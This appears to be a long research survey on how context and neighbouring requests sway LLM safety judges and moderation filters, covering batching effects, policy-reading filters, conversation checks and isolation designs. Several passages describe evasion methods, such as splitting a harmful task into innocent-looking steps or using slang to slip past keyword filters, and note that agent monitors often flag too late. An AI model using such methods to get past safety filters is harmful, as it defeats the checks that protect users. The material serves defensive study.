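### The case that judges are too rigid

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, argue that models judging safety change their verdicts too rarely. They tested ten general models and three dedicated filters. For each model they calculated

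sensitivity = (requests whose verdict changes when the prompt includes an explanation) / (all requests)

This figure is a flip rate, but a flip here can be an improvement. If users write "alky" to get a request about alcohol past a keyword filter, a judge that doesn't know the word needs to be told what it means.

One set of 194 English requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, near the end of many of the models' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, by an average of 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges could already interpret these requests. Explanations changed verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which suggests that they mainly affect judges that have little information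 about the subject.

Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges explanations that belonged to other requests. F1 barely changed, and they conclude that judges are robust to irrelevant context. But F1, like accuracy, can stay the same when verdicts flip, because the flips can cancel out. The judges that changed the most verdicts after relevant explanations also tended to change the most after irrelevant ones. Nemotron Safety Guard, a dedicated filter, changed the most verdicts in every experiment.

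The evidence for rigidity is stronger in tests that changed the safety policy. One altered policy classed all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a risky subject as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Leaving out the original policy made almost no difference to accuracy, so the judges may have been relying mainly on what they learned in training.

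A control experiment suggests that most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule. When the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless topics. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse, perhaps because their training ties the word "unsafe" closely to particular kinds of harm.

Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy. Accuracy improved in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68% to 49%, so some of the additional changes were mistakes.

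The rigidity also depends on how the policy changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four small general models judge records of AI agents at work. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. These judges followed an instruction to be more lenient, which may be easier than treating a familiar kind of harm as safe.

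### Reacting to the wrong text

A filter can react to irrelevant text and still fail to use relevant text. In this invented example, the filter labels a request unsafe when its estimated probability of harm is 50% or more.

| Harmful request | Added text | Probability before | Probability after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a scam, plainly worded | Encyclopedia passages about banking | 54% | 46% | Wrongly changes to safe |
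| Help with a scam, in new slang | An explanation of the slang | 10% | 40% | Wrongly stays safe |

The explanation changes the probability almost four times as much as the passages do, but only the passages change the label. A low flip rate is therefore good for irrelevant added text but bad for text that reveals what a request means.

Current general models can make good use of a relevant earlier message. *DailySafe* (2026) edited one earlier user message in 60 conversations and left the final request unchanged. In one conversation, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17% of trials when the danger was present and 85% when it was not. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. These figures describe replies to users rather than safety labels, but they show that language models don't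 have to be rigid.

### Harmful sentences in long inputs

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* tested three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no dedicated filters. The models first judged sentences one at a time. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Collection | Actually harmful | Flagged | Harmful sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 71% | 89% |
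| Offensive language | 33% | 69% | 89% |
| Toxic comments | 11% | 37% | 98% |

Llama 3 found most of the harm by flagging far too much. The researchers then mixed harmful and harmless sentences in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked Llama 3 to identify the harmful ones by number. The share of sentences it flagged came closer to the share that was actually harmful, but it found fewer of the harmful sentences. A moderator who checked only how many sentences were flagged could think the model had improved.

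Adding harmless sentences was enough to produce the effect described earlier, in which models miss more of the harm when it makes up less of the input. Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably near the start of the list and least reliably near the end, and it found open abuse more easily than implied abuse. Dilution may help explain why Wikipedia passages led input filters to miss harmful queries, but it can't be the whole explanation, because one passage caused almost as many flips as ten.

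### Filters on conversations

A filter may need earlier messages in a conversation to recognise harm. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps that look harmless on their own. Llama Guard 3 flagged more tasks as it saw more steps, rising from 4% after the first step to 12% after two and 22% after three. Even with every step in view, it flagged only 27%, and the three Qwen3Guard models flagged 15 to 17%.

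Results vary widely between filters. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested two small filters on 750 conversations that gradually became harmful and 222 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.695 and Qwen3Guard had 0.997, where guessing would give 0.5. But the harmful and ordinary conversations came from different collections, so a filter could have scored well partly by recognising differences in style.

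A filter also has to flag a conversation at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 ways of monitoring AI agents. They counted a first flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carried out the harmful goal. When users had split that goal into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones well, but all 17 did poorly on timing.

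*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a filter for companion chatbots whose training targets this problem. It learns from two versions of the same conversation, one labelled "safe" that stops before the first harmful reply and one labelled "unsafe" that includes it. Because both versions share a history, the filter has to base its label on the new reply.

### Filters that read a written policy

Newer filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard read a policy that the platform supplies, which should make them easier to adapt than filters with fixed categories. However, a long policy is another source of distraction. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies that averaged 16 to 33 rules, depending on difficulty. The models had to identify exactly which rules a conversation broke.

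| Model | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 13.6% exactly right | 32.3% exactly right |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% exactly right | 37.1% exactly right |

Applying one rule at a time helped the dedicated filter far more than the general model. Part of the gain came from the exceptions and conditions that the researchers also gathered for each rule. On the simplest policies, whose rules don't depend on each other, the filter improved only from 38.6% to 46.5%.

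Alloula and colleagues found that a filter given a policy may not follow it. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained to overcome this problem. Its training examples pair the same content with different policies and label it according to each one, so the filter can't succeed by memorising which subjects are usually unsafe.

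## When should neighbouring requests change the answer?

A neighbouring request should change the answer if, and only if, it gives information about the harm the target request could cause. Few people would dispute this principle, but it is less obvious which neighbours give such information.

### The case for independence

Two people who post the same words under the same rules should get the same decision. If a platform removes one comment and keeps an identical one because the two were in different batches, nothing either author wrote or did explains the difference. The other comments in each batch came from strangers, and a stranger's comment is normally no evidence about anyone else's.

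Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) argue in detail against this kind of luck in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, although they studied luck in training rather than in batches. They trained models to detect toxic text several times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The versions were about equally accurate, yet the decision on about 30% of the texts could change with the seed. The versions often disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous, so borderline cases can't explain all of the disagreement. Arbitrary decisions were also more common for texts about LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

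Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. They object mainly to the arbitrariness rather than to errors, since a coin will often give the right verdict. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that permits limits on free expression only when the law provides for them and they are necessary. They acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds states rather than companies, but they use it as a common standard. Neither a random seed nor the contents of a random batch can justify a restriction under that standard.

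Batch luck is worse than training luck because identical comments can get different judgments on the same afternoon. Once a platform has chosen a trained model, the training seed affects everyone who posts the same words in the same way. But batch luck is also milder, because bad luck in one batch doesn't carry over to the author's next one.

That second point matters to Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anyone by itself. They think the serious problem arises when the same arbitrary rule repeatedly shuts a person out. On their view, someone whose comment is removed because of the other comments in its batch has a fairly weak complaint. But a platform tells its users that it will judge their comments by its published rules, so they can reasonably object if something else decides the outcome.

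A defender of batching could also reply that a borderline comment has no correct verdict, so its author loses nothing they were entitled to. The platform could still apply one rule to all such comments, such as leaving them up.

### What an earlier request can reveal

The case against independence is strongest when the neighbour comes from the same person. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask a chatbot a certain question want to use the answer to hurt someone. Suppose also that people with harmful intent are 20 times as likely as others to have sent a particular earlier request. Here is how that would work out for 10,000 users who ask the question:

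| | Harmful intent | No harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 9,900 |
| Share who sent the earlier request | 40% | 2% |
| Users who sent the earlier request | 40 | 198 |

Of the 238 users who sent the earlier request, 40 have harmful intent, which is about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 20 = 20/99

Odds of 20 to 99 correspond to a probability of 20/119, or 16.8%. The shares of 40% and 2% are illustrative, and any two shares with a ratio of 20 would give the same answer.

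Now suppose the earlier request was to add up a restaurant bill. Both groups are equally likely to ask for that, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of harmful intent stays at 1%.

Even at 17%, about five out of six of these users mean no harm, so whether the model should refuse depends on the stakes. If helping a user with harmful intent is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is better when 10p > 1 − p, where p is the probability of harmful intent. This is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the model should answer at 1% and refuse at 17%. If helping the harmful user is only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%, and the model should answer at both probabilities, even though the earlier request is good evidence of harmful intent.

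An earlier message can also make a request look safer. If harmless users are five times as likely to send it as users with harmful intent, the probability of harmful intent falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But people with harmful intent can also claim to be nurses, for example, and the more often they do, the less that claim should lower the probability.

A model can easily overcount the evidence in a long history. Two earlier requests with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would raise the probability of harmful intent from 1% to 80%, but only if the requests are independent among people with the same intent, which they seldom are. A crime writer who asks one question about poison will probably ask several, so the second adds much less evidence than the first. A model that treated every question as independent evidence would soon be almost certain that the writer was a murderer.

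Earlier requests can also matter because people can divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Someone who already has the first four steps of an attack needs only the fifth, so answering the fifth request does more damage in that conversation than in a new one.

OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to take neighbouring requests into account. Developments Today's *OpenAI shifts safety attention from single prompts to evolving context* reports the company's argument that harmful intent may become clear only across a sequence of messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports safety gains of up to 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of 16% in those about harming others. We also need the rate of unnecessary refusals to judge whether the change is an improvement overall, because a model can do better on dangerous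 conversations by refusing more often in all conversations.

### A test for relevance

The calculation suggests a test: a neighbour should count only if it changes what a well-informed judge would believe about the harm. In symbols, a neighbour n is irrelevant to a target t if

P(harm | t, n) = P(harm | t)

A well-informed judge knows the language, the subject, the rules and how common harm is, but knows nothing about the particular case beyond what is in the context. Because this judge already knows how common harm is, it would learn almost nothing from a random batch of neighbours. A judge who didn't know this could take 24 friendly neighbours as a sign that harmful comments are rare on the platform.

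Explanations of slang are an awkward case because a well-informed judge would already know the slang. An explanation should still change the verdict of a filter that can't interpret it, since the new verdict will be closer to the well-informed judge's. Alloula and colleagues similarly treat context as evidence that should move a judge more when its prior belief about a request is vague.

The test also counts against much of the influence found in random batches. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so rearranging unrelated comments shouldn't change a verdict. Yet rearranging them caused most of the flips in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. A model's earlier ratings aren't new evidence either, because the model derived them from comments it can still read. If a high rating for one comment raises the next rating, the model is at best counting the same text twice.

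### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

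KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, describes several of the rules:

- A model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the context is out of date or that the model has misread it.
- It should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred.
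- If something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

These rules are mainly about memory and preferences, but they also suit judgments of harm. A user's statement that they want to hurt a flatmate deserves very different weight from an inference that the user seems angry, and a model that doesn't separate statements from inferences may treat them alike. KIberblick adds that OpenAI says its own models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

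The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as adjusting to context without overgeneralising or overriding a request's details. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. His worry is fair here, because almost everyone agrees about the restaurant bill and the threatened flatmate.

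Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses harmful intent more directly. It says Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and choose the response that would work best across all of them. This resembles the calculation above, in which the earlier request narrowed the group from 10,000 users to 238. The constitution also says that clear ill intent can justify refusing something Claude would otherwise do. For example, Claude should explain how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not if the user says they want to steal from their grandmother's account. Imagining the full range of senders is also meant to help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

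### Facts about the user

Context can change how harmful an answer is even when nobody has bad intentions. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

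To measure such differences, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that contained no information about the user. Another OpenAI model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular users. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance had written the user profiles. The table shows the average ratings across the three chatbots.

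| What o3 knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers were identical in every row, so the ratings fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users only because o3 was given information about who would receive the advice. That information also raised some ratings, most clearly for financial advice to people with few problems.

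The exact size of the drop is uncertain because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of experts. The highly vulnerable profiles also combined several problems, such as debt, illness and isolation, and o3 may have rated answers lower for any user who seemed to be struggling. Rating the fitness advice for a user whose only problem is debt would help show whether o3 was responding to the relevant facts.

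In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues gave the chatbots a chance to adapt by adding up to five facts about the user to the question. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below those from a judge given no information about the user. The chatbots evidently used the facts to some extent, but less than they should have, going by o3's ratings.

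These profiles were not earlier requests, but people often reveal the same facts in conversation. If the 17-year-old mentioned the treatment ten messages ago, that message passes the relevance test and should affect the fitness advice.

### Can comparison improve judgment?

Neighbouring requests might also help a judge by giving it something to compare against. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some people saw only one of two dictionaries, while others saw both.

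| Dictionary | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a flaw. Seeing both dictionaries let people compare the number of entries, which matters more, and most of us would say the second column is more sensible.

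Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov (2002) made a similar argument about punishment in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*. When people judge a case alone, they compare it mainly with others of the same kind, so they can set penalties for different kinds of wrongdoing that they would reject if they saw them together. In one experiment, people set punitive damages for a company whose pyjamas had caught fire and burned a child, and for a bank whose dishonest dealings had cost another bank $10 million. People who judged one case at a time punished the bank more, but those who compared the cases punished the pyjama company more.

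If this applies to harm ratings, a model that rates every comment alone might judge each one against others of its kind, and so give a nasty insult the same rating as a mild threat.

*BatchEval* (2024) tried to improve language models' ratings of text quality by letting the model compare texts. The model rated texts in batches over several rounds, with a deliberate mix of better and worse texts in each batch, and the method averaged each text's scores. These scores correlated about 10% better with human ratings than the best earlier methods' scores, and cost about a third less to produce. The models used are now several generations old. A higher correlation across the whole collection also doesn't show that individual texts got stable scores, just as overall accuracy can stay the same while individual judgments flip.

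However, comparing every comment with a fixed set of examples is very different from comparing it with whatever else is in its batch. In Hsee's experiment, everyone who made a comparison saw the same pair of dictionaries. A random batch might set one person's insult beside recipes and another person's similar insult beside death threats. The model may then rank comments more sensibly within each batch but judge the two insults inconsistently. *BatchEval* partly accounts for this by controlling the mix in each batch and averaging over several batches.

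Fixed examples are also compatible with the test for relevance. They teach the judge what the scale means, and a judge who knows the scale well can learn little from a random neighbour. Language models may need these examples less than Hsee's participants did, because their training data already contains many insults and threats, but this is a guess.

### A batch from many users

When comments come from unconnected people, the test nearly always supports judging each one independently. A stranger's death threat in another thread doesn't make "Nobody asked you, clown" any more or less harmful. The model should still see the post that the comment replies to, since the reply's meaning can depend on it.

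Coordinated abuse is the main exception. If 500 accounts send the same person "Nobody asked you, clown" within an hour, each comment is mild but the campaign is harassment, so anyone judging one comment would want to know about the other 499. But a random batch is a poor way to find out, because one batch might contain ten of the comments and another only one, and the model would then treat participants in the same campaign differently. The platform would do better to search for campaigns and apply one decision to all the comments in each.

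### A batch from one user

One post can be good evidence of what the same person means by another. "See you at the ground on Saturday" sounds friendly alone, but it is alarming if the person who posted it has spent the week threatening a referee. But the threats should not change the judgment of a soup recipe from the same person, because the recipe can't hurt anyone, whatever that person intends.

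If a platform uses people's history, two people can get different decisions for the same words. This still treats like cases alike if only one of them has threatened the referee, because that person's own conduct makes the cases different. The platform should rely on what the person wrote rather than on how many flags the account has, since other requests in the same batch may have caused some of those flags.

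The person who sends a batch may also not have written it. For example, a volunteer moderator might paste 25 threats into a chatbot and ask which ones break the rules. The threats reveal something about the people who wrote them, but little about the moderator's intentions. If they came from 25 different accounts, they are also unrelated to each other.

### A conversation that changes subject

The nurse who plots a murder mystery and then asks about the maximum dose of a sedative is a harder case, because the topics are close. Very few of the many people who enjoy inventing murders ever commit one, so an hour spent on characters and alibis should raise the probability of harmful intent only slightly, if at all. Nurses also need to know the maximum dose, which is a standard safety fact. The model should therefore answer, unless the story contained something more specific, such as a real patient's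 name and medication.

The user who said they wanted to hurt a flatmate has given much stronger evidence. If that user asks for a pasta recipe, the model can help, because the recipe adds almost nothing to the risk. But if they ask about the sedative 40 messages later, the threat still matters, even if every message in between was about cooking. A later message could weaken the evidence, for instance by making clear that the threat was a line from a film. Asking the user about the threat is less useful than asking in the case of the changed bank details, because someone who planned to hurt the flatmate would have a strong reason to lie.

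A request that the model has already refused may reveal something about the user, but the refusal itself adds no further evidence about them. A refusal to rank airlines made several of Jordan's models less willing to criticise an advertising agency, although the likely harm had barely changed. A well-informed judge would have answered the second request the same way with or without the earlier refusal.

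## Which designs make a judgment independent of its neighbours?

The surest way to stop unrelated comments from affecting a verdict is to keep them out of the model's context. A platform can send each comment in its own prompt, or change the model's software so that comments in the same prompt can't influence each other. Voting, new instructions and extra training can reduce the influence of neighbouring comments, but they don't guarantee independence.

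### One comment per prompt

A comment judged in its own prompt has no neighbours to influence the verdict, although numerical noise will occasionally change the verdict. Xie and Alanwar recommend single-item grading for ambiguous judgments. The drawback is that the platform has to send the same instructions with every comment.

Prompt caching removes most of that cost. As a model reads each token, it computes numbers that it uses again when reading later tokens. It reads from left to right, so the numbers for the instructions don't depend on the comment that follows. The provider can store them once, reuse them for every comment and charge less for those tokens. The stored numbers contain nothing about earlier comments, so caching doesn't make a judgment depend on them.

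The input cost per comment depends on the length of the shared instructions (S tokens), the length of the comment (L tokens), the number of comments in a batch (k) and the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price (c). This example uses S = 1,000, L = 50, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

| Design | Formula | Cost per comment, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without caching | S + L | 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 |
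| Alone, with caching | cS + L | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Batched, without caching | S/k + L | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Batched, with caching | cS/k + L | 4 + 50 = 54 |

At $1 per million input tokens, grading a million comments one at a time with caching would cost $150, compared with $90 in batches without caching and $54 in batches with it. The formulas leave out the model's output and the one-time cost of filling the cache. Single-item grading with caching is cheaper than batching without it when c is less than 1/k, which here means batches of fewer than ten. A platform that runs a model on its own servers can reuse stored instructions with almost no extra computation, so it processes about 50 tokens per comment whether it grades them singly or in batches.

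Caching works only if all the shared text comes before the comment. Xie and Alanwar's prompts ended with the question "How harmful is each comment?", which would need to move to the start. Commercial providers also cache only instructions above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. The 500-token instructions that Matter and colleagues used for forum posts would fall just short of the lowest minimum.

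Longer instructions can therefore be cheaper. If the minimum were 1,024 tokens, the 1,000-token instructions would fall short and each comment would cost 1,050. Adding 100 tokens to the instructions would reduce that to 110 + 50 = 160.

### Several comments in one prompt, kept apart

Even with caching, separate prompts waste some computing power, because the chip has to fetch the stored instructions from memory for every prompt. Glavas, Vedula and colleagues avoided this in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) by putting many questions in one prompt and isolating them from each other. They tested the method on questions about documents, but it would also suit a batch of comments.

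The method changes a part of the model called attention. When the model processes a token, attention gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. An attention mask sets some weights to zero. In an ordinary batch, the mask hides only later tokens, so the model can use all 25 comments and the first eleven ratings when it writes the twelfth rating. The stricter mask limits it to the instructions, the twelfth comment and whatever it has already written of that rating, which is the same information it would have if the comment were the only one in the request.

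Masking the other comments isn't enough, because the model also receives each token's position number. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and comments of 50 tokens, the first comment would normally occupy positions 1,001 to 1,050 and the twelfth 1,551 to 1,600. The twelfth would then be further from the instructions, which could affect its rating. Glavas and colleagues give each item the position numbers it would have alone, so in this example every comment would start at 1,001 and every rating at 1,051.

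The labels in the prompt can also reveal a comment's position in the batch. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) removed the order from the options in multiple-choice questions. When they put the option numbers back, accuracy improved, but the guarantee of order-independence no longer held because the numbers imply an order. A batch should therefore give every comment the same label and let the software track which rating belongs to which comment.

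In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) measured how much the mask and the position numbers each contribute. They had a model rank 25 films for a user, then shuffled the films and compared the rankings. An agreement of 1 means the ranking never changed.

| What they changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Position numbers only | 0.54 |
| Mask only | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.99 |

Most of the independence comes from the mask. The isolated model ranked films slightly less well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a similar model that could see all the films together. Bito and colleagues suggest that the isolated model loses useful comparisons. That matters when choosing the best of 25 films, but probably less when rating each comment on a fixed scale.

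Some masks isolate items only partly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' mask hides the options from each other, so their order doesn't affect the answer. But changing one option still can, because text written after the options can draw on all of them. If a model wrote its ratings after a batch masked this way, each rating could still depend on which comments were in the batch. Judging each comment separately isn't enough either if the model reads the whole batch first. The closed model in Xie and Alanwar's Chinese tests works this way, and its decisions still changed.

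Partial isolation also gives the model unfamiliar input, in which several tokens share one position number. For most of the models McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested, accuracy stayed within the range that reordering the options normally produces, but Llama 3's accuracy was about as low as with its worst ordering. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, improved accuracy by training a model on this format. Full isolation avoids the problem because each answer draws on the same tokens as in an ordinary single-item prompt. Glavas and colleagues' method needed no extra training and answered up to seven times as many questions in the same time without losing quality.

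A shared step elsewhere in the system can make a judgment depend on its neighbours again. *Bongard* (2026) describes a model that answers several questions at once about the same material. Its answers stayed the same when the researchers reordered, renamed, deleted or added other questions, but they ran that test with one feature switched off. When it is on, the model reads the instructions for all the questions along with the material, so one question could affect the answer to another.

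Masks require control over the software that runs the model. A platform that uses a commercial model through an ordinary API usually can't change them, so it has to send one comment per prompt to guarantee independent judgments.

### Votes over several batches

Xie and Alanwar tested whether majority votes could make verdicts on batched comments stable. They randomly divided the same comments into batches in two different ways, had each model rate every batch in nine orders, and took a majority vote. The table shows how often the votes from the two groupings disagreed about harm.

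| Model | One order | Three orders | Five orders | Nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 12.4% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Granite | 14.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4 | 18.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Using nine orders for each batch left 52 to 60% of the flips across the harm and grading tasks. Reordering can't remove the effect of which comments are in a batch, because the same 25 comments stay together. But under the threshold model, nine orders would still leave 42 to 45% of the flips even if batch membership had no effect, because the number of flips falls much more slowly than the variance that causes them.

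Voting also costs more than isolation. In the earlier example, a cached batch costs 54 tokens per comment, so voting over three orders costs 162 and over nine costs 486. A cached single-item prompt costs 150 and has no neighbours.

Taking a majority vote over different batches also removes the effect of which comments happen to share a batch, but the result can still differ from the verdict a comment gets alone. The majority vote of fifteen random batches disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4 to 17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9 to 19.8% for a single batch. More votes give a better estimate of the verdict the model usually gives a comment in a batch, which for some comments differs from the verdict it gives them alone.

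### Moving the threshold

Some models flag fewer comments in batches than alone. A platform could correct for this by lowering the threshold until both methods flag the same number. Xie and Alanwar tested this correction on the majority of fifteen batches, using the model's probability of a flag instead of the rating itself. These are the shares of harm decisions that differed from single-item grading:

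| Model | Original threshold | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-4 | 17.8% | 8.9% |
| Granite | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| GLM-4 | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The adjustment removed about half of the disagreement for Gemma-4 and Granite, which had flagged far fewer comments in batches. It made almost no difference for the other three. A new threshold can correct a general fall in ratings, but it can't help when batching raises the ratings of some comments and lowers those of others. Xie and Alanwar chose the threshold on the same comments they tested it on, so a platform that chose it on last month's comments would probably do worse.

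The closed model gave a similar result on Chinese comments. Adjusting its threshold changed the share of decisions that differed from 6.5% to 6.6% on one collection and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other.

### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to judge each item on its own doesn't ensure that it will. Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt contained this instruction, but placing items in a new random batch still changed 11 to 22% of the grades that counted as decisions. The instruction may have helped a little, but they didn't test the same prompt without it. In their work on Chinese comments, the effect persisted when they quoted the target inside the question and when they removed a phrase telling the model to read it in context.

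Giving the model a personality can make its judgments less dependent on their neighbours, but the effect varies by personality and model. In Chen and colleagues' study of search results, telling each of the three models to act like an emotionally stable person reduced the influence of earlier passages in six of eight setups. Telling them to act like a careless person helped in at least seven setups for both Llama models, but in only three for GPT-3.5. The study didn't test whether the scores remained accurate.

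Platforms could also mix comments they expect to flag with comments they expect to leave up. In chutapp's *AMEL*, Temkit suggests this for anyone who can't give each item a fresh conversation, but warns that some drift will remain. Balanced histories also shifted the answers in that study. Platforms would also need a rough verdict on every comment before arranging the mix.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested a kind of mixing on search results. Their system scored 100 passages in five prompts of 20. Normally the first prompt contains the passages that an earlier search ranked highest, and the last contains those it ranked lowest. Spreading high- and low-ranked passages across all five prompts improved ranking quality from 0.370 to 0.422, where 1 is perfect. But it barely changed how consistently the same passages passed a threshold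 after reshuffling. Mixing may make scores from different prompts easier to compare without making each score stable.

Showing a model the same reference examples with every comment is a fairer way to give it something to compare with. The platform could include in its instructions one correctly labelled comment for each rating from 0 to 4. With caching, five examples of 50 tokens each would add the equivalent of 25 full-price tokens per comment. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the order of labelled examples can affect a model's accuracy, so the platform should choose one order and keep it.

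Adding examples to the prompt doesn't isolate a comment from the other 24 in its batch. The examples might still reduce flips by making the scale clearer. A platform could test this by regrouping the same comments with and without the examples.

### Training for consistency

Training can reduce a model's dependence on order more than any of these prompt changes. Frohmann and colleagues trained models to give each passage the same score wherever it appears in the prompt. In each training step, the model scores the same 20 passages in two random orders. The training then penalises two things:

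- the difference between the model's scores in one of the orders and a set of target scores
- the difference between the scores that each passage gets in the two orders.

Suppose a passage scores 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other. The average is 0.6, each score is 0.1 away from it, and the consistency penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. Without the target scores, a model could avoid the penalty by giving every passage the same score. When Frohmann and colleagues left the targets out, the model became consistent but its scores no longer reflected relevance.

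The effect was measured by comparing which passages passed a threshold before and after reshuffling. The overlap is the number that passed both times divided by the number that passed at least once.

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.44 |
| Ordinary training on the target scores | 0.66 |
| No extra training, average of ten orders | 0.71 |
| Consistency training | 0.84 |

If 100 passages pass each time, an overlap of 0.84 means about 91 are the same, and 0.66 means about 79 are. The ordinary and consistency-trained models ranked passages almost equally well, at 0.449 and 0.459, so a test of ranking quality would have shown little of the difference in overlap. GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model, ranked passages slightly better than either but had an overlap of only 0.71.

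Consistency training roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but the finished model needs to read each set of passages only once. The method reduced order effects in all 12 models that Frohmann and colleagues trained. It also helped when they replaced some of the competing passages, although the training had never included such changes. This suggests that it could reduce the effect of which passages are in the set, as well as the effect of their order.

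The method still lets some decisions change, and the experiments tested judgments of relevance, quality and correctness, not harm. In *Safety in Batches*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) restored refusals with related training on batched examples. A platform that can train its own model but must keep batching would have good reason to try consistency training on harm ratings.

### Checks on a conversation

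Isolation is harder to apply to a conversation because some earlier messages should affect the judgment. A safety check that reads only the latest request prevents the nurse's murder mystery from influencing the result, but it also misses the threat against the flatmate. A check that reads the whole conversation has both in its input.

A platform could run both checks and compare their verdicts:

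| Latest request only | Whole conversation | What the platform could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Answer |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Refuse |
| Safe | Unsafe | Find out which earlier message made the difference |
| Unsafe | Safe | Find out whether an earlier message explains the request |

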